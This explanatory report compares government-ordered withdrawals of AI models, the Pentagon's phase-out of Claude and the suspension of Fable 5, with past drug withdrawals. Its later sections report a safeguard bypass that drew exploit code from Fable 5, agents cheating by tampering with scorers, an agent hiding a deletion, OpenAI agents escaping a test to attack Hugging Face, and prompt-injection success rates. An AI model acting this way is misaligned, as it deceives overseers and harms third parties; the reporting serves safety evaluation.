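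Some people thought the change would be easier. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", which the magazine took to mean minutes of work. Palantir had an interest in saying so, since its Maven contracts could be worth more than $1 billion and its customers needed reassurance that the platform would survive without Claude. Still, the narrow claim about swapping models is plausible. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that Claude worked on classified networks more like a chatbot than an agent. It sat on top of existing software, summarized information and had no connection to weapons. Such a tool has fewer connections to remove than an agent that carries out a long task by itself.

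The magazine argued that the slow part would come afterwards, when people had to rebuild what surrounded the model and learn to use the new one. People who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers needed a second look. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, expected them to keep checking for Claude's mistakes in a new model and miss different ones. If she is right, a substitute as accurate as the original can still cause more errors for a while, and the most expert users, who had tailored the old model most closely to their work, would have the most to relearn.

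These views conflict less than they seem to. Installing a model can take minutes, but getting permission to install it takes months. Kahn herself said that even getting Microsoft Office installed at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Retraining and testing may well be the slowest steps for a private company, but at the Pentagon nobody could begin them on a classified network until a rival model was approved to run there.

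For unclassified work, however, the department's GenAI.mil portal already offered Gemini, and it added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Someone who wanted help with a memo could use Gemini throughout the phase-out. A programmer who had relied on Claude Code could not use the portal in the same way, because even in September it did not let users build agents or connect it to other software.

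### Users who delayed the change

Many users did not want to give Claude up. Early in the phase-out, Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Air Force Times they considered it better than its rivals. One contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. He said the department's technology staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". An official said people were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over the order.

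Some staff who had used Claude to search large data sets were instead doing the work themselves in Microsoft Excel. According to the report's sources, the military also kept using Claude in the conflict with Iran after the designation, as the six-month phase-out allowed.

Several users delayed removing Claude because they expected the ban to end. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to move fully to a rival or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

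Such delay can be reasonable for each office, even if it defeats the purpose of the phase-out. Suppose switching models costs an office 100 if it starts at once and 150 if it waits until the last minute. If the office sees a 40 percent chance that the ban will end before then, waiting costs an average of 0.6 × 150, or 90. Waiting is cheaper in this example whenever that chance is more than one in three. A phase-out gives users time to switch, but they will use it to switch only if they believe the withdrawal will last.

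Companies that depended on the Pentagon's approval moved faster. Alexander Harstrick, whose firm J2 Ventures invests in defense start-ups, said within days of the order that ten of them had "backed off of their use of Claude for defense use cases" and were replacing it. Capital Brief relayed his comments, along with a report that larger contractors such as Lockheed Martin would probably do the same. Harstrick said most of his companies had large defense contracts and so read the rules strictly. They had only started to replace Claude, so his account is better evidence of their willingness to switch than of how well a rival served them.

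Outside the government, the dispute attracted customers to Claude. More than a million people a day signed up for it in the week of the formal designation, according to company figures in Fortune (2026). This fits the evidence that consumers can easily take up a rival chatbot. The figure does not measure how many of them stopped using ChatGPT or Gemini, and a new account may add very little to the company's computing load.

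### How far the Pentagon had got

Replacing Claude took longer than the department had planned but less time than Saunders had estimated. In June, three months into the phase-out, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI had announced an agreement to supply those networks, so at least one rival was willing from the start, but it did not yet have a working, approved installation.

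On September 10, eight days after the 180-day limit, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved. He said Maven had changed over "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If the department kept to that date, the phase-out lasted about seven months from the formal determination.

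Michael did not say whether the 90 percent referred to systems, users or the amount of work, and the last tenth may have included the hardest cases. He also had a reason to describe the change as a success, because he had led the dispute with Anthropic. But the figure is at least a reasonable guide to the pace, since an official who wanted to impress reporters would be unlikely to volunteer that the job was unfinished after the deadline.

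The reviews may have taken less than 12 months because the department treated the change as urgent, which could have moved AI models ahead of other software. Another possible reason is that only the model inside Maven changed, whereas Saunders was speaking of replacing one system with another. In either case, the time certification normally takes is a poor guide to the minimum time it needs. Faster approval may also have meant less testing, though nothing published appears to show whether the department relaxed its checks.

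Michael said that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Months earlier, however, contractors and staff had told Air Force Times that Claude was superior. Both accounts rest on a few people's impressions, and Michael's was secondhand. The models had also changed in the meantime, so the same user could have preferred Claude in March and ChatGPT in September. Michael was comparing new versions of ChatGPT with whatever version of Claude remained on the network, which was probably an old one because the department was removing it.

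One official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was less satisfied. The official paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. They blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which cannot work inside an email inbox or run agents, rather than the quality of its models. A rival model can be as good as the one it replaces and still serve users badly because of the system they use to reach it.

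Michael called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on a single model a mistake that would have mattered even without the dispute. The department now has several suppliers, so it would have more alternatives if it lost another one.

### The courts

The legal case was still open in late November. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and two courts reached opposite results.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against contractors dealing with the company. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reports that the department kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin found inconsistent with any real fear that the company would sabotage its software. Lin accepted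 that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the risk came from what Anthropic could do to the model, whatever its motives. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the court took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforced the limits in its contract.

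The majority also considered whether Hegseth should have taken a less drastic step, such as examining each use of Claude separately. It accepted his preference for "a clean break" over the delay, cost and uncertainty of an inquiry into every contractor's use. The department instead gave everyone more time, so nobody had to decide which uses qualified for an exemption.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (November 20, 2026), Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

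A victory would not necessarily bring Claude back to the Pentagon. The department has already done most of the work of leaving, and returning would require more reviews, rewritten prompts and retraining. After a long withdrawal, the difficulty of switching begins to favor the replacements over the original supplier. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

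### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small number of trusted partners in an Anthropic program called Project Glasswing. Its purpose was to help them find and fix software weaknesses before attackers found them.

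Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With certain prompts, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. When the US government learned of their report, it placed both models under export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. The June 12 order barred foreign nationals, both abroad and in the United States, from accessing the models.

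American citizens could in principle have kept Fable 5, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives this explanation and the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
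| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

The suspension lasted 19 days, about six times as long as Fable 5 had been on the market. Some customers waited longer because Anthropic restored the model on its own services first. It promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

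The government had in effect exempted American users, but the exemption was useless because the supplier could not tell who qualified. Pharmacists can check a prescription, and Philips could ask patients how ill they were. An AI company that sells access over the internet may know little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card. To have any chance of checking who qualifies during an emergency, it would have to build a system beforehand.

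Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so Fable 5 became slightly worse for some users. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable Claude model.

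That automatic transfer handles single requests to a running model. Anthropic does not mention any such transfer during the suspension. It had suspended only the two new models, so people could still choose Opus 4.8, but a company whose software specified Fable 5 would presumably have had to change the setting. That would have taken most customers minutes, since they had probably used an older Claude model until three days before and still had their prompts for it.

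### What Fable 5's customers did

No published data appear to show where Fable 5's users went during those 19 days. The card-payment study by Egan and colleagues ends in April 2026, and later card records might not help much either. Subscribers who lost Fable 5 still had the other Claude models for the same monthly fee, so a switch back to Opus 4.8 would not appear in payment records.

Evidence from an earlier release suggests that most users stayed with Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew its users mainly from the previous Claude model. If Fable 5's first users also came from the previous Claude model, the easiest response to losing Fable 5 was to go back. This is an inference from a different model at a calmer time, and the order may have worried some customers enough to try a competitor, particularly if they feared that the government would restrict other Claude models too.

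Claims that customers left Anthropic in large numbers therefore need independent figures to support them. Companies that sell access to several models, or help customers move between them, gain business when people fear depending on one supplier. Such a vendor may truthfully report more inquiries or new accounts after June 12 even if few customers moved their work. Articles about the shutdown can also contain simple mistakes, such as Cripps's misreading of the a16z survey.

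Useful data would follow the same customers from early June to late July and record how much work each gave to Fable 5, to other Claude models and to rivals. The data would show what share of Fable 5's work moved to each alternative (the diversion ratio) and what share customers postponed. The fall in Fable 5's own use would not be informative, because Anthropic had switched it off. Postponement may have been common, since the suspension was short. A company halfway through testing Fable 5 could delay the test for three weeks with little disruption.

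The partners using Mythos 5 probably had the most to lose. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model, which would mean that nothing else could fully replace it for that work. Some of these partners got it back four days before the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was more dangerous in the wrong hands.

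Nationality and trust seem to have counted for more than the lack of a substitute in the early return of Mythos 5, although it resembles the special treatment of ventilator patients in the Philips recall. The organizations that regained access early were few, American and known to the government, so officials could approve them one by one. Glasswing's foreign partners presumably needed Mythos 5 just as much, and they were still waiting on June 30.

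### How the substitutes compare

The five tests of a substitute clearly separate the two cases. The table compares the substitutes users had on the day each order took effect.

| Test | Claude on classified networks | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the job well enough | Probably for much of the work, though many users preferred Claude | Yes for most users, who had relied on older models until that week; doubtful for Mythos 5's partners |
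| Enough for everyone | Little or no approved capacity at first | Probably, because Anthropic's other models kept running |
| Arrives in time | No; most of the change took about six months | Yes, within minutes for simple uses |
| Users may lawfully use it, and can afford and operate it | Not until it passed security reviews; users also had to learn it | Yes, usually through the same account |
| Lacks the original fault | In part; rivals accepted different terms but can also change their models | Doubtful, since Anthropic found that other models could produce the same output |

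The main obstacle to replacing Claude at the Pentagon was permission. Security reviews limited how many models staff could use and how soon, so the number of AI companies was a poor measure of the available substitutes. If the department had approved a second model in 2025, staff would still have had to rebuild workflows and learn the new model's mistakes, but they could have started in the first week.

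Anthropic suspended two models and kept the rest, so Fable 5's users could switch to Opus 4.8 without a new contract. The computers that had been running Fable 5 were presumably free to run Opus 4.8, which the earlier calculation of spare capacity did not allow for.

The last test is the hardest to apply to the Pentagon's replacements, because people disagree about what the fault was. If it was Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term allowing any lawful use, a rival that accepted the term did not share the fault. OpenAI took the contract on those terms, but after protests from its staff and the public it added limits on surveillance much like those Anthropic had wanted, according to Scientific American. If the fault was a supplier's power to change how a model behaves, every AI company shares it. Judge Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would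 have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The supply of substitutes did not decide whether the government acted in either case. Hegseth banned Claude when the classified networks had nothing ready to replace it. The lack of a replacement did affect how he banned it, since staff and contractors got six months to stop using it, and the department took somewhat longer. The withdrawals of the drugs Lotronex and Propulsid followed the same pattern. The government gave Fable 5's users no time, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that officials had first checked what those users could turn to. Officials may have acted at once because they thought the danger was urgent.

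### Why the comparison is weak

By the definition used here, Fable 5 was barely a relied-on product, except perhaps for a few of Mythos 5's partners. It had been available for only three days when it was switched off in June 2026, and a careful company needs weeks to test a new model before giving it important work. Switching it off was easy, as withdrawing a drug in its first week would be. A suspension after a year of use would be a much better test, because by then customers would have built agents around the model and stopped maintaining the prompts for its predecessor. Claude had been on classified networks for more than a year when Hegseth banned it, so the difference in speed between the two withdrawals may reflect how long people had used each product as much as what substitutes they had.

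The Pentagon's order also came from a contract dispute, not from any discovery that Claude gave dangerous answers or had failed in an operation. The department could therefore let staff keep using it for six months, even in a war, without exposing them to a known defect. If the model had begun to give false intelligence, the department would have faced a much harder choice between using it during the phase-out and doing without it. The length of the phase-out shows roughly how long the Pentagon needed to replace Claude under pressure, but not how much danger it would have tolerated in the meantime.

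The Pentagon dispute was political and could end with an agreement any day, which encouraged staff to wait. Fable 5's users had to wait for a technical repair and the government's approval of it. Neither group knew how long the withdrawal would last, but Pentagon offices with a six-month deadline could keep using Claude in the meantime, while Fable 5's users had to switch to something else immediately.

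The government ordered both withdrawals, and Anthropic opposed the first order and disputed the evidence for the second. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether an AI company would suspend a popular model on its own initiative, as Merck did with Vioxx. Anthropic did decide on its own in June to suspend Fable 5 for Americans whom the order had not covered, but it had little choice because any other course risked breaking the law. The model was also too new for the suspension to lose Anthropic much established business.

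## When the substitute has the same fault

The easiest substitute to adopt is one that closely resembles the withdrawn product, but it can also be dangerous in the same way. If a drug's benefit and its harm come from the same effect on the body, another drug with that effect is likely to do the same harm. Two AI models with similar training may also fail in similar ways.

In the earlier comparison, the product's harm (h) was 10, the substitute's harm (k) was 2 and the switching cost (w) was 1. If the substitute has the original fault in full, k rises to 10. Even with full coverage, the withdrawal then does not reduce the harm, and it still incurs the switching cost.

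Often nobody knows at the time whether the substitute has the fault. Suppose the probability that it does is p, and that k is 10 if it does and 2 if it doesn't. The substitute's average harm is then 2 + 8p. With full coverage, withdrawal reduces harm if p is below 0.875. With 90 percent coverage, the users who go without add 4 units to the average, so p must be below about 0.46 for withdrawal to reduce harm.

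A less similar substitute can therefore be worth extra trouble. A substitute with a switching cost of 4 and a 10 percent chance of the fault has an average total of 6.8, compared with 7 for one with a switching cost of 1 and a 50 percent chance. On their own, most users would probably choose the second, because they feel the switching cost at once and may never hear about the fault.

### Bextra and Celebrex

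Bextra and Celebrex were COX-2 inhibitors like Vioxx, which made them obvious replacements in 2004 but also gave doctors reason to suspect they carried the same danger. In April 2005 the FDA officials Jenkins and Seligman concluded that all three drugs raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and that the trials did not clearly show the older NSAIDs to be safer for the heart.

The FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra but let it keep selling Celebrex with a prominent warning. Both drugs carried a heart risk, but Bextra could also cause rare, life-threatening skin reactions, and nobody had shown that it had any advantage over other NSAIDs. The agency wanted a similar heart warning on the older prescription NSAIDs.

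A patient who moved from Vioxx to Bextra in October 2004 had to switch again about six months later, and faced a heart risk on both drugs. The decision to withdraw Bextra also shows how a shared fault can protect products. The FDA could remove Bextra because other drugs in the family remained, but if it had removed every painkiller with a heart risk, millions of people in pain would have had very little left to take.

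### What doctors prescribed after zomepirac

Zomepirac, sold as Zomax, was an earlier NSAID that could cause a sudden and sometimes fatal allergic reaction. Its maker, McNeil, launched it in November 1980 and wrote to 200,000 doctors about the danger in April 1982. A week later the company began a large sales campaign. On March 3, 1983, a television station in Syracuse, New York, reported five deaths, and McNeil recalled zomepirac the next day.

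*Examining Product Risk in Context* (Ross-Degnan, Soumerai and colleagues, 1993) used New Jersey Medicaid records to find out which drugs replaced zomepirac. It compared 260 primary care doctors who had each prescribed zomepirac at least ten times with 308 who had not prescribed it but had prescribed other NSAIDs at least ten times. Zomepirac made up a steady 11 percent of the first group's painkiller prescriptions, and the warning letter had no visible effect on that share. The table shows how the first group's prescribing changed after the recall, relative to the comparison group.

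| Type of painkiller | Change in share of prescriptions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Zomepirac | −11.0 |
| Other NSAIDs | +6.8 |
| Products containing barbiturates | +2.7 |
| Propoxyphene, an opioid | +2.1 |
| Other opioids | −0.5 (could be chance) |

The other NSAIDs, the closest substitutes for zomepirac, largely lacked its fault. By one estimate that Ross-Degnan and colleagues cite, a severe allergic reaction was 500 to 1,000 times as likely on zomepirac as on the others. The less similar substitutes had different dangers. Barbiturates and propoxyphene can be habit-forming, and propoxyphene had caused many deaths from overdose.

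The researchers estimated that zomepirac caused 0.9 to 2.7 deaths per million prescriptions. They cited an estimate of about 50 deaths per million for propoxyphene, roughly 40 percent of them from overdose. For every million zomepirac prescriptions that disappeared, about 190,000 would have gone to propoxyphene. At those rates, the extra propoxyphene would have led to about 10 deaths, or about 4 counting only overdoses, compared with the 1 to 3 deaths that the recall prevented.

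That arithmetic is crude. The zomepirac figure is based on deaths reported to the FDA, and some probably went unreported. The patients who overdosed on propoxyphene may also have differed from those who had been taking zomepirac. Ross-Degnan and colleagues had no data on deaths among these patients and did not conclude that the recall increased deaths. They could follow prescribing for only six months after the recall. But their study shows that the benefit of a withdrawal depends on what users switch to, and that about four in ten of the lost prescriptions went to drugs with serious risks of a different kind.

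Zomepirac also shows that a closer substitute is more dangerous only when it shares whatever causes the harm. Its allergic reactions presumably came from something particular to that drug, so related drugs mostly didn't cause them. The heart risk of Vioxx seems to have come from the same action that relieved pain, which is why the rest of its family had the risk too.

### Fear of a shared fault after fen-phen

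Patients often can't tell whether the remaining drugs have the same fault, and some assume they do. In September 1997 Wyeth withdrew two weight-loss drugs, Pondimin and Redux, because they could damage heart valves. Six million Americans had used them, many with another drug, phentermine, in a combination called fen-phen. Phentermine stayed on sale, as did several rival drugs.

Cawley and Rizzo (2005), in *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals*, looked for the effect of withdrawals on those rivals. They studied six classes of drugs that had each had a member withdrawn, using 124,314 yearly records of adults from 1996 to 2002. The records came from the American household survey that supplied the earlier evidence on Vioxx. They allowed for the general growth in prescriptions and for patients' health, age, income and insurance. Merck's charitable foundation paid for the research.

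Cawley and Rizzo wrote in their summary that the remaining drugs on the whole gained users, but their results for weight-loss drugs suggest the opposite. Compared with 1996, the odds that someone was taking one of the remaining drugs were 33 percent lower a year after the withdrawal and 56 percent lower after three years. The odds that an existing user would quit roughly doubled in the first year, though that estimate comes from 297 records and is only weakly significant. In the version published three years later, *Spillover effects of prescription drug withdrawals* (2008), they reported stronger evidence of losses than of gains across the six classes.

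They also set out when the remaining drugs should gain:

users of the withdrawn drug who switch > extra users of other drugs who quit + people who would have started but do not

Pondimin and Redux had 47 percent of their market, so many people could have switched. But of the 19 people in the survey who had taken either drug in 1997, 18 took no weight-loss drug from the class the next year. If that proportion held for all users, and if market share reflects the number of users, the remaining drugs gained about 5 switchers for every 100 users they already had. That gain would have been canceled if the share of their existing users who quit had risen by 5 percentage points.

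Fear is not the only possible explanation. The withdrawal removed phentermine's partner drug as well as a competitor, so some people may have stopped taking phentermine because they had only ever wanted the combination. The survey covers only one year before the withdrawal, and there was no comparable class of drugs without a withdrawal to compare with this one. The results for other classes were mixed. Use of the remaining heartburn and cholesterol drugs rose by about half after Propulsid and Baycol were withdrawn, but it had already been rising.

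If fear did drive people away, it reduced coverage just as a shortage would have. Some of that fear was reasonable. Meridia, one of the weight-loss drugs that remained, had a different but also serious fault. It raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and it left the American market in 2010 for that reason.

### Different models, same mistakes

Researchers can compare AI models much more cheaply than drugs, by giving the models the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public ranking and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

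On the smaller ranking, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. On the larger ranking, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

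Changing supplier made little difference. On the smaller ranking, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. When both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, agreement rose by about 13 points. A user who switches from one highly accurate model to another is therefore moving between the models most likely to make the same mistakes.

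Some of this agreement is harmless, because models that agree on the right answer are marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one question every model chose the same answer, and on six more all but one did, because the test was flawed.

More recent results suggest the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. When 15 models voted, the majority was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time.

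These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how many of a model's errors would remain after a switch. Suppose the new model also fails on half of the questions the old one got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases. Then 30 percent of the old errors remain unchanged, 20 percent are replaced by different errors, and half disappear. A wrong answer in an exam is also a much milder fault than one that would lead to a suspension, and nobody knows how well one predicts the other.

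Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organizations make decisions with the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan argued in 2021 that firms can do worse when they all hire with one algorithm. Correlated errors produce some of the same effect even when the firms choose different models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent.

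Other researchers expect monoculture to help applicants on average, because those who get offers can choose among more of them. But if one of those 20 firms had to stop using its model because the model unfairly rejected good applicants, a rival model might well reject most of the same people.

### Other models and the Fable 5 order

After the June 2026 order, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic considers less capable than Fable 5, found the same software weaknesses. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.4, produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those weaknesses.

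If the fault was the ability to produce that output, then k equals h and the suspension removed almost none of the danger. Users who went back to Opus 4.8, and attackers who went to any of the eight, still had that ability.

Anthropic wanted its model back on sale, so it had a strong interest in this result. It chose which models to test and how. It describes the government's side only briefly in its account, though it also reports that researchers at a government testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

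There is a reasonable case for the order even if Anthropic's tests were accurate. Fable 5 shared Mythos 5's full hacking abilities, which Haiku 4.5 does not have, and officials who saw one safeguard fail could have worried that the next failure would expose those abilities. On that view, the fault was a weak safeguard on an unusually dangerous model, and the substitutes did not have that fault. Anthropic answers that the technique worked only for routine defensive tasks and exposed none of the stronger abilities.

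Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score such bypasses on four criteria. One is how much more a bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow. A bypass would score low if other models could already do the same thing, so shared fault would become part of the decision. The rule sensibly avoids withdrawals that achieve nothing, but it could also excuse every company, since a danger present in all their models would count as minor for each one.

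### How much the danger differs between models

All models can share a fault that is still far worse in some of them. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, this test covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

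| Model | Maker | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A company that replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-6.2 Astra would cut the rate by a factor of almost 80, but one that had to give up Fable 5.2 and chose Grok 4.7 would multiply it by 12. Small differences are less reliable because there were only 25 scenarios. The plausible range for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests but also sells private ones to AI developers.

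The best replacement depends on which danger prompted the change. Gray Swan also tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed at 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google's newest models were among the safest against these attacks, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models cheated less.

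No model is entirely free of cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five took banned shortcuts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that nobody had prompted the models to cheat and its automated monitor probably missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool the scoring system. OpenAI's models now have the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test, but even 0.8 percent is one run in 125, and a large company may start thousands of runs a day.

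### One model or the whole method

Companies now train most leading models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the desired result. If a program checks the result and a model finds a way to fool the program, training rewards that too. This method, which all the makers use, is therefore likely to produce a tendency to cheat. Faisal also cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

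The effect of withdrawing an AI model depends on whether its fault is specific to that model or comes from the method its rivals also use. A mistake in one company's training data or safeguards leaves rival models usable, so the main obstacles to a withdrawal are the rivals' capacity and the expense and effort of switching. A fault in the shared method affects every rival to some extent. Suspending one model then moves its users to others with the same weakness, and suspending all of them leaves users without any model.

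The distinction is not absolute, as the spread in Gray Swan's results shows. Makers that use broadly the same method ended up with very different rates, so their choices about how to score a model's work, or how to correct it afterwards, presumably have a large effect. For a fault of this kind, it is useful to compare the old model's rate with the proposed replacement's. Often the quickest way to do so is to test the replacement on the cases that exposed the fault. Anthropic did this with eight models within about two weeks, but both of its own models had already been switched off by then.

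### Going back to an older model

An older model from the same company is a third option, and for many users the easiest to switch to. They may still have prompts that work with it, and they know from experience where it fails. An older model also avoids dangers that come from new abilities. For example, older Claude models cannot match Mythos 5 at finding software weaknesses, so going back to one would remove that risk.

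An older model is a poor substitute if its maker has since reduced the fault in question. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent, so a company that suspended Opus 5.5 for cheating and went back to Opus 5 would probably see more cheating. Google's worst result also came from an older model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, while its Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs. Flash was a smaller, cheaper kind of model, however, so its age may not be the reason.

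Older substitutes can have the original fault too. Five of the eight models that reproduced the Fable 5 demonstration were earlier Claude models. Ibuprofen and naproxen had been used for decades when Vioxx went off sale, but the FDA still decided in 2005 that drugs like them needed a heart warning. A long record makes a product's faults better known, which helps users who can guard against them. If the older models and the rivals all have the fault too often for a user to accept, the only substitute left is a person.

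## Human work as the fallback

Human fallback means that people resume a task after the AI system doing it is switched off. People resemble an AI model less than any rival model does, so they are the least likely to share its fault. There are exceptions, since a hiring model that unfairly rejects good applicants may have learned to do so from recruiters' past decisions. But the main difficulty with human fallback is getting people back to the work.

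People can take over the work of a withdrawn product only if there are enough of them and they still have the skill. They also need the records and tools for the job, and time to take it up. A failure in any one of these can stop a service. A fully staffed office, for example, can do little without its customers' files.

### How many people are left

Suppose 100 people handle a company's 5,000 customer requests a day. The company brings in AI, and over a few years it cuts the staff to 40 while requests double to 10,000. If each person can still handle 50 a day, the remaining staff can answer 2,000, or a fifth of the total:

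coverage = (staff now ÷ staff before) × (old workload ÷ new workload) = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

The growth in requests reduces the share that staff could handle almost as much as the job cuts do. The staff could cover 40 percent of requests if only the cuts had happened, and 50 percent if only the growth had. A company that dismisses nobody but gives all the new work to AI can therefore still end up with enough staff for only half its requests.

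To answer every request again, the company would need 200 people, which means hiring 160. If it hired 20 a month and trained each for a month, this would take about nine months. A suspension as short as Fable 5's, which lasted 19 days, would end before the first recruits finished training. Overtime would help sooner, but a quarter more hours would raise the share of requests answered only from 20 to 25 percent.

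Staffing across whole industries has fallen far less. Call centers are among the workplaces most exposed to chatbots, and *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce analytics firm Revelio Labs, puts their worldwide headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show headcount lower than a year earlier, and the most recent drop was the steepest.

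The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the outsourcing industry in the Philippines, a center of the trade, was still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025.

A 5.3 percent fall in headcount would barely weaken the fallback if the workload had stayed the same. But headcount does not measure the extra requests that AI now answers, and in the example those mattered almost as much as the job cuts. Individual companies may also cut a much larger share of jobs than the average. The head of TaskUs, a large call-center operator, has said that AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent.

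Companies can fall back on former employees for a while. According to Revelio Labs, half of the call-center workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs went to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Many of them could presumably return and be useful within days if the company still had desks, phones and supervisors.

### Whether they can still do the work

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation erodes the skill people need when it stops. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators monitored an automatic system and had to take control if it failed. Manual control skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong with the process, which demands more skill than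 an ordinary day.

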